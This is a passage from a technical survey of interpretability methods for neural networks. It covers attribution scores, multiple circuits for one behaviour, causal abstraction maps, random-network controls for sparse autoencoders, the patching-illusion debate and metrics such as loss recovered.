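The scores for $f$ and $g$ are the same, although the models respond to a small change in opposite ways. The score for $h$ is zero, although $h$ responds as strongly as $f$. Each score correctly describes the difference from the baseline and misleads only someone who takes it to describe what happens near $x = 1$.

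The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score, we can bend the model elsewhere to change its average on the baseline until completeness gives that score. This requires that part of the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, and that the possible models include ones with such bends, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because we can choose a model that depends on only one of them. So for any two behaviours near the input, there are two models that show them and have the same score. A test that uses only the score and labels every "rising" model correctly with at least 90% probability must also label some "falling" model as "rising" with at least 90% probability.

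This is a worst-case result, so it might not describe trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then used explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the model at the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. The image test was hard because each input was a single pixel, which usually has little effect on a classification.

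People rely on such readings. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero scores to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows only that the scores could not establish this conclusion, not that it was wrong.

They propose testing the model directly, by changing the input many times and watching the output. Their formula bounds the number of trials needed. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Five random trials would detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false positives. For ten inputs changed together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

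### Many circuits for one behaviour

An explanation that describes the inside of the network, as a circuit does, can also fit and be wrong, because there are several ways to compute even a very simple function. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true. We can compute it as "$a$ or $b$, and not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | not both | $a$ without $b$ | $b$ without $a$ | Answer from either formula |
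|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas always agree on the answer, but their intermediate steps differ. A network can also use both at once. Let four neurons compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

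and let the network answer "yes" if $\tfrac12(h_1 - 2h_2) + \tfrac12(h_3 + h_4)$ is greater than ¼. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ follow the "not both" formula, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ follow the "without" formula. Either pair alone contributes ½ when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and 0 otherwise, so either pair is a perfect circuit, like the two separate circuits in Hadad and colleagues' toy network. Someone who had found only $h_1$ and $h_2$ would expect the network to fail without them, but it would still answer every question correctly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since both have two neurons.

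In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for alternative explanations in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR. When they ran each possible circuit as a separate network, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly.

They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of $a$ and $b$ are true. It counts as "$a$ or $b$" if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and as "$a$ and $b$" if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. They kept a description only if each neuron's gate followed consistently from those before it. Each circuit had about 536 such descriptions on average, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

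They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried out its steps. There were 56 formulas for XOR within the depth they allowed. They tried only two of them on this network, and each fitted perfectly in some places, 159 in total. They checked these matches by intervening on the neurons and confirming that the output changed as the formula required.

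Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one description. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of descriptions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

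Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same problem in large models. Suppose the score for an answer is the sum of contributions from 40 components, and the total lies between 0 and 100. The components have about 1.1 trillion subsets, but there are only about 100,000 possible totals to three decimal places, so an average of 11 million subsets share each total. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, a small difference in the total won't change the answer. The paper proves that several circuits with little overlap can match the same behaviour, assuming that contributions approximately add up. The proof doesn't show how often researchers will come across such circuits.

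Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for such circuits in three language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. A demonstration by the company Goodfire prompted the experiment. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a larger model, the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz used similar two-step questions, chose 12 neurons for each, and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the right one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

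Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four, eight or seven neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened mostly when the model's original preference was weak, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "weak" after seeing some of the data. The search covered only those 12 neurons, so it would have missed any alternatives elsewhere in the model.

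A group of neurons can also pass the usual tests without containing the information it seems to contain. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But the chosen neurons' activations hardly varied between questions, so replacing them with those from a question about a different country also did almost nothing. The zeroing result therefore doesn't show that the neurons store facts about capitals. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a similar result for circuits made of larger components. Across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the circuit for a different task, because the circuits shared most of their components.

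### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to match a network to an algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the objects match in each pair, then compares the two results. For AA and BC, the results are "yes" and "no", so the answer is "no".

We can now replace only the result of the first check with the result from another input, DE and FF, where the first pair don't match. The algorithm then compares "no" with "no" and answers "yes". If some part of the network represents the first check, copying that part's activations from a run on DE and FF into a run on AA and BC should also change the network's answer to "yes". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If it always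 does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

Networks rarely store each step of a computation in its own neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They then swap some of the resulting values and reverse the function. The map is usually linear, like a rotation, because researchers assume that networks represent features as directions. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

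*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which a change of coordinates seems to create a step. The task is to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one. A three-step algorithm for this checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. Suppose a system has two internal values. One records whether the first pair match, and the other is the final answer, which the system works out from all four objects in a single step. It never separately checks the second pair. But the two values are equal exactly when the second pair match, so we can define the missing check as "the two values are equal". In these coordinates, the system counts as carrying out the three-step algorithm.

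Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no restriction on the map, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that it has room for the algorithm's steps, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that some pattern of activations in each layer leads to each possible output. They argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. Because different inputs produce different activations, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm in the network's place, acting as a lookup table that supplies, for every swap, activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

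Sutter and colleagues tested how far this goes in practice with Pythia language models, which had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal step, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. For the map, they trained a separate reversible network. With a complex enough map, the algorithm fitted perfectly even when the Pythia models had random weights and could not do the task at all. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. (Running a method on random networks is also a common control experiment.)

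The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted almost perfectly from the start, so its fit did not show whether the model had learned anything. By contrast, the fit of a linear map improved roughly as the model's performance did.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tried to match a small network to an algorithm that copies its first input and then computes the answer directly. Even their complex maps did no better than about 50%, which they attribute to the maps still not being complex enough.

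The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of deciding how complex a map to allow between a network and an explanation of it. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss anything the network represents non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect fit. There is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow in between.

### How researchers respond

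One response is to use only linear maps. This is reasonable if language models mostly represent information linearly, and Geiger and colleagues know of no step of an algorithm that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly. But other researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even a linear map fitted better than the model performed the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear maps but could not justify the preference formally.

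Restricting the map doesn't remove the ambiguity between circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two causes of ambiguity. Sometimes there is too little data to choose between explanations, and allowing fewer or simpler ones helps. Other times the network has several mechanisms that each produce the behaviour, and researchers have to intervene in more ways. In the four-neuron network, removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together would show that something else can also produce the answer.

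Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem, and would even say that the network implements every algorithm that fits. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. They think a good explanation helps predict what the network will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. They cite work by Huang and colleagues where steps located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that compares prices in Canadian dollars might be asked to compare them in Turkish lira.

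This is close to the standard that separates understanding from false confidence, and the maps for the Pythia models fail it. Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect results on sentences held back from training when the names were familiar, but the fit was poor when they tested a map on sentences with names it had not been trained on. Testing on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough, and researchers have to decide in advance which differences matter. New inputs also cannot separate two explanations that agree on every input, like the two formulas for XOR. And cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, some hidden behaviour can escape any efficient inspection.

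A more relaxed response is to accept several explanations as long as each serves its purpose. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules, without treating one description as the true one. Similarly, someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different description from someone who wants to detect deception. This is a good answer when the explanations differ in purpose or level of detail, but Méloux and colleagues kept both the same and still found explanations that contradicted one another.

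Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network's behaviour has a correct explanation, because the network's internal steps are already an implicit one. Even if this is true, researchers still need evidence to identify that explanation, and the tests described here often can't provide it.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what people do with the explanation. If they only need a set of neurons that changes an answer, any set that works will do. The ambiguity matters more when a company submits a circuit to a regulator as evidence of how its model works. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies this case by varying seven choices researchers must make in the analysis, and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. For the four-neuron network,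 that would mean reporting both pairs, so a reader would know that removing either pair leaves the answers unchanged.

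## Control experiments on explanation methods

A control experiment tests an explanation method on a case where researchers already know the answer. Often the case is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method's explanations are as convincing for this network as for a trained one, a convincing explanation doesn't show that a network learned anything. Researchers can also plant known features in artificial data, or build a network whose parts they know, and check whether the method finds them.

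Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, recall two early examples. In one, from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which shade each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to a network's classification. For one popular class of methods, the maps did not depend on whether the network had been trained. Such a map could therefore outline a bird without reflecting anything the network had learned about birds.

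The other example concerns BERT, an early language model. Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts on which it is most active. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with different collections of text, so that each served as a control for the others, and got conflicting interpretations of the same neuron. If a neuron responded to both song titles and dates, its top examples in a collection with few dates would all be song titles, and a researcher who looked only there would give it an incomplete label.

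### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-weights test on sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the finished version, on the version from before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

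They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote a description of each feature from examples. It was then given new text with certain tokens marked, and used the description to predict whether the feature was active on those tokens. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model and were further apart in the smaller ones.

To check that the score could come out low, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. The scores fell almost to chance.

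This suggests why a random network can have features that are easy to describe. It still responds to the word "dog" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "dog" and accurately described as "the word dog", but whose structure comes from the text. The trained and random models did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. In the trained models, features covered more tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while in the random models they stayed on one token or a few. The autoencoders may therefore have found something real in the trained models that the standard score couldn't detect.

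### Random dictionaries and known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations whose features they knew. They made each activation by adding up about 20 directions, out of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They configured each autoencoder with the total number of features and the number active at once, which nobody knows for a real network.

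When all the features were equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs recovered almost none, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 features, although its reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, each of the four designs accounted for 71% of the variation. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong.

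Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and compared normal autoencoders with handicapped ones. An autoencoder's encoder detects features, and its decoder holds the directions that rebuild the activations. They froze one or the other at random values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

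The soft-frozen autoencoders scored close to the normal ones. They scored 0.79 on reconstruction, against 0.85 for the normal autoencoders. They scored 0.88 against 0.90 on the accuracy of feature descriptions, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing single facts, such as which country Paris is in.

These are the study's main results, but a soft-frozen direction is far from random. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, it can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction worth learning. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen autoencoders are a stricter control, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction (about 0.6) and on editing facts (0.57 to 0.63).

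Even full freezing made no difference on another common measure, which picks the single feature that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews and tests how well it classifies new ones. Autoencoders with random, frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as normal ones, while guessing would score 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of autoencoders.

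Tests on artificial data don't show how well autoencoders do on language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block to be active at once. Each neuron adds a known vector to the output, so the directions an autoencoder finds can be compared with the true ones. An autoencoder trained on one layer's output found directions with an average similarity of 0.465 to the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Both had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Ordinary models are probably harder, since nobody builds them to fit an autoencoder's assumptions.

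### From finding a feature to using it

The description scores in these experiments are averages that count every feature equally, but some features are more active than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each. The ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of all activity on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more often near-copies of each other. A good average score can therefore hide poor descriptions of the features that contribute most.

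Researchers also tend to rank features by how closely their activity correlates with some behaviour, then remove or amplify the top ones to change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such rankings do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, or even its sign. Ordinary inputs vary a model's activations only in certain directions, and an intervention may push them in another. Two models could therefore give the same outputs on all ordinary inputs but respond to the intervention in opposite ways. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about importance scores relies on a similar possibility.

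In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the problem.

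The main experiment used four pairs of models and autoencoders to test predictions of whether removing a feature would make the answer more or less likely. Predictions from a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, had the right sign in 17–35% of cases. That is worse than chance, perhaps partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when a feature is active only on earlier ones. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. Computing the gradient takes one extra pass through the model per prompt, so avoiding the probe's errors takes little compute.

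Autoencoder features can still be useful for particular tasks. On AxBench, a test of how well different methods steer a model towards a topic, autoencoders had done worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that bad labels partly caused this result. They matched features to tags that people had put on their own forum posts, such as "baseball", then held a feature's activity at a high value while the model wrote. Another language model rated the text for fluency, following the instruction and including the topic. With the new labels, autoencoders steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a light form of further training, but still did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

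Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering also guards against the BERT illusion, because if a feature's label merely fits one dataset, steering with that feature will usually fail to produce text about the labelled topic. However, their procedure discarded features that scored poorly on a measure of steering ability, then kept only the 50 best matches. The result supports using selected features for steering, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

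### The patching illusion

Interventions can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed for patching along a direction. In this method, researchers replace only the part of a layer's activations that lies along one direction, hoping to find the one that carries some piece of information, such as the order of two names.

Makelov and colleagues' simplest example is a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden values from the input $x$, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The input reaches the output through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also varies with the input but has no connection to the output. They call $h_2$ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

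Now take the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, and patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1:

1. The activations in the two runs are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Along $v$ they measure $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$.
2. The difference is $4/\sqrt2$. Adding that much of $v$ to the second run adds 2 to $h_1$ and 2 to $h_2$, giving $(3, 2, 1)$.
3. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

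The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, so a researcher would conclude that $v$ carries the input. But the difference between the runs came entirely from $h_1$, which cannot affect the output, and the patch changed the output only through $h_2$, which never changes in normal use. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not have changed the output.

Large models have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each layer's feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on later computation.

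Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to somebody. The right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal about which name came first, and that the neurons in one particular layer contribute little to that signal. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would carry the signal when patched, both in those neurons and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much patching reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, on average. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name moved ahead.

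| What they patched | Loss of the right name's lead | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the layer removed almost half of the lead, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The direction that the same search method found in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as a success for the method.

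They found similar directions for facts, such as which city a landmark is in. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a popular way of editing facts by making a small change to the weights. This would explain the earlier puzzle of why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they point out that the patch in the GPT-2 layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. The right name's lead can shrink by half without changing any answer, for example if its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components that each removed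 half of the lead would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiment on facts, which fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. They suspect that such a direction would not work for any other pair, and say that researchers should fit each direction to many examples and test it on new ones. This criticism seems fair, and it applies to any explanation with adjustable parts.

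Wu and colleagues' most technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, $h_3$ obviously carries the signal, and patching it from 5 into 1 gives 5. When they remove its disconnected part, they are left with $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector gives only 1.8. But they get 1.8 because they don't rescale the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the activations become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5 again, so the test doesn't reject $h_3$. It doesn't detect the illusory direction either, because without its disconnected part that direction points the same way as the shortened $h_3$. The copying network has only one output, so it is too small for the test to be informative.

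The two groups agree about the measurements, since Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and flipped about 4% of answers in the layer and 70% in the residual stream. They disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard directions with disconnected parts as an ordinary feature of a network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, because rotating the coordinates could make the illusory direction look like the real one. In a language model, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

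A patch that depends on activity that never occurs on ordinary inputs is misleading, whatever we call it, to someone who wants to know how the model works on those inputs. Comparing the direction with the whole component is an easy way to notice this.

### Two pipelines that failed

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use established methods to study how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog.

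Abdelhalim and colleagues first looked at attention weights. If a head attends strongly from "Labradoodle" to "dog", a researcher might conclude that it has picked up the relation between the two words. This assumes that the activations at the position of "Labradoodle" still represent that word several layers later. They found that by the middle layers, the activations had become mixtures of several positions and had lost much of their similarity to the original word. When they shuffled the words' vectors or added noise, the attention diagrams still looked linguistically meaningful. They give no figures for this part, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was.

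Their other method predicts properties that people have listed for a concept, such as what a dog eats, from the vector that BERT assigns to the word. Researchers often take success as evidence that the model encodes the properties. As a control, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the lists with random ones that were equally sparse. They also had the method predict each list from itself, to estimate the best score it could reach.

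| Collection of properties | Real lists | Best possible | Shuffled lists | Best possible, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The real lists scored at least 2.4 times as high as the shuffled ones in every collection and came closer to their best possible score, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that the shuffled lists did nearly as well. The control does show that part of the score has nothing to do with meaning. Another test replaced only the categories, so that a dog might count as a kind of furniture, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A small drop might be expected, since all the other properties were still correct. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests, which is that a score from this method means little until someone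 subtracts the score that meaningless lists get.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such controls routine. Its title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that appeared to respond. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false positives.

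The paper reproduces this error with a BERT model that has random weights. Some of its activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. In harder cases the effect is real but has nothing to do with training. To detect these, the paper runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on, say, 100 copies with random weights, then counts how many copies do at least as well. If there are $b$ of them among $B$ copies, the p-value is

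$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

If none of 100 copies does as well, $p$ is about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper tries this on linear probes. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after passing through random layers. The comparison with random copies measures what the trained layers add.

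A third test used a Pythia model and the locations of places around the world. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the vectors passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones, so training added something here. But the improvement over random layers was much smaller than the improvement over guessing.

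The broader proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. Along with a diagram and a faithfulness score, a study of a circuit would then report how much the circuit changes with a different dataset or random seed, how well the same search does on randomised networks, and whether other circuits fit equally well.

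Besides using random weights, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers, or use a copy of the model from early in training. Each comparison answers a different question. Some require no more computation than one run of the model, so computation is a poor reason to omit them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

Some researchers would rather judge explanations by whether they are useful. The paper replies that a test of usefulness without a comparison can also produce dead salmons, or spurious findings. It admits that its scheme does not stop researchers from choosing a question that favours their preferred explanation, though readers could at least see the choice.

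Like a sampling bound, the p-value comes with a stated level of certainty, but it measures how likely random weights are to give such a good result. It doesn't limit how often the network fails. A circuit search could score better on the trained network than on any of the 100 random copies and still return a circuit that misses half of what the trained network does.

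## Measurements of how much of a network has been explained

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much an explanation leaves out by replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Researchers usually report the damage from such a replacement as a rise in the model's loss. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

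### Loss recovered and compute lost

To put the damage on a scale, researchers usually also measure the loss with the layer's activations set to zero. The share of loss recovered is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 10 with the layer's activations removed, and 2.4 with the explanation in their place. The explanation reverses 7.6 points of the 8-point increase, so it recovers 95%.

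Almost anything would score well on this scale, because a model with a loss of 10 is nearly useless, and guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. If the researchers had replaced the activations with their average values instead of zeros, and the loss had risen only to 4, the same explanation would have recovered 80%.

Another way to judge the damage is to ask how much training it undoes. Loss falls slowly but fairly predictably as developers spend more compute on training. If it falls as compute to the power −0.05 (again an illustrative figure), then multiplying the loss by 1.2, from 2.0 to 2.4, is equivalent to dividing the compute by

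$$1.2^{1/0.05} = 1.2^{20} \approx 38.$$

With the explanation substituted in, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with 1/38 of the compute. The 95% figure describes the same substitution.

Measurements on real autoencoders show the same contrast. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. By the usual measure it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same year, Bushnaq estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder at a single layer usually degrades a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying a circuit of features requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which may degrade the model further.

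Bushnaq suspected that many people outside the field had missed this because papers report loss on a linear scale. With the exponent of −0.05, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to dividing the compute by about 315, while an equal rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to dividing it by about 8. Gao agreed in a reply that the zero baseline gives misleadingly large numbers.

The conversion to compute has problems too. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is usually hard to find the right curve for a given model, and that nobody really knows how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality. A small error in the exponent also changes the answer a lot. If the exponent is −0.07 instead of −0.05, the 1/38 becomes about 1/14. One also can't tell from the figure which abilities the explanation lost, because a model with a faulty layer may do most things slightly worse, while a model trained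 with less compute may lack some skills entirely.

### What circuit tracing explained

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's circuit tracing to try to explain individual answers from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a transcoder that covers all of the model's layers, then drew a graph for each prompt showing which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

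The graph for a prompt matches the model's output exactly because the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real outputs for that prompt. They add it as "error nodes", which influence the answer but have no description. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is complete, since much of the influence on the answer can come from nodes that nobody understands.

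Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believed they had captured only a small part of the mechanism. Researchers rarely publish such a success rate, and it is useful to have one. But the team chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying, so the rate does not estimate how often the method would work on prompts from the model's users.

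### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Circuits have their own replacement test, in which researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and report how much of the model's performance remains. The result depends on what they substitute for the removed parts. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 points, with 3 coming from the circuit and 1 from the rest of the model.

| What replaces the rest of the model's activity | Its contribution | Lead that remains | Faithfulness |
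|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Its average over similar prompts | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Its activity on a prompt with the opposite answer | −1 | 2 | 50% |

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found this sensitivity in published circuits. Scores changed considerably with seemingly minor choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. The researchers concluded that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. When the answer to every prompt in a set is a name, replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages over the set preserves the information that the answer is a name, so the circuit only has to choose which one. Replacing them with zeros means the circuit must also work out that the answer is a name.

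Averaging over prompts can also hide errors, because they can cancel out. If the full model's lead is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's lead is 7 on one and 1 on the other, both average 4 and the circuit looks perfectly faithful.

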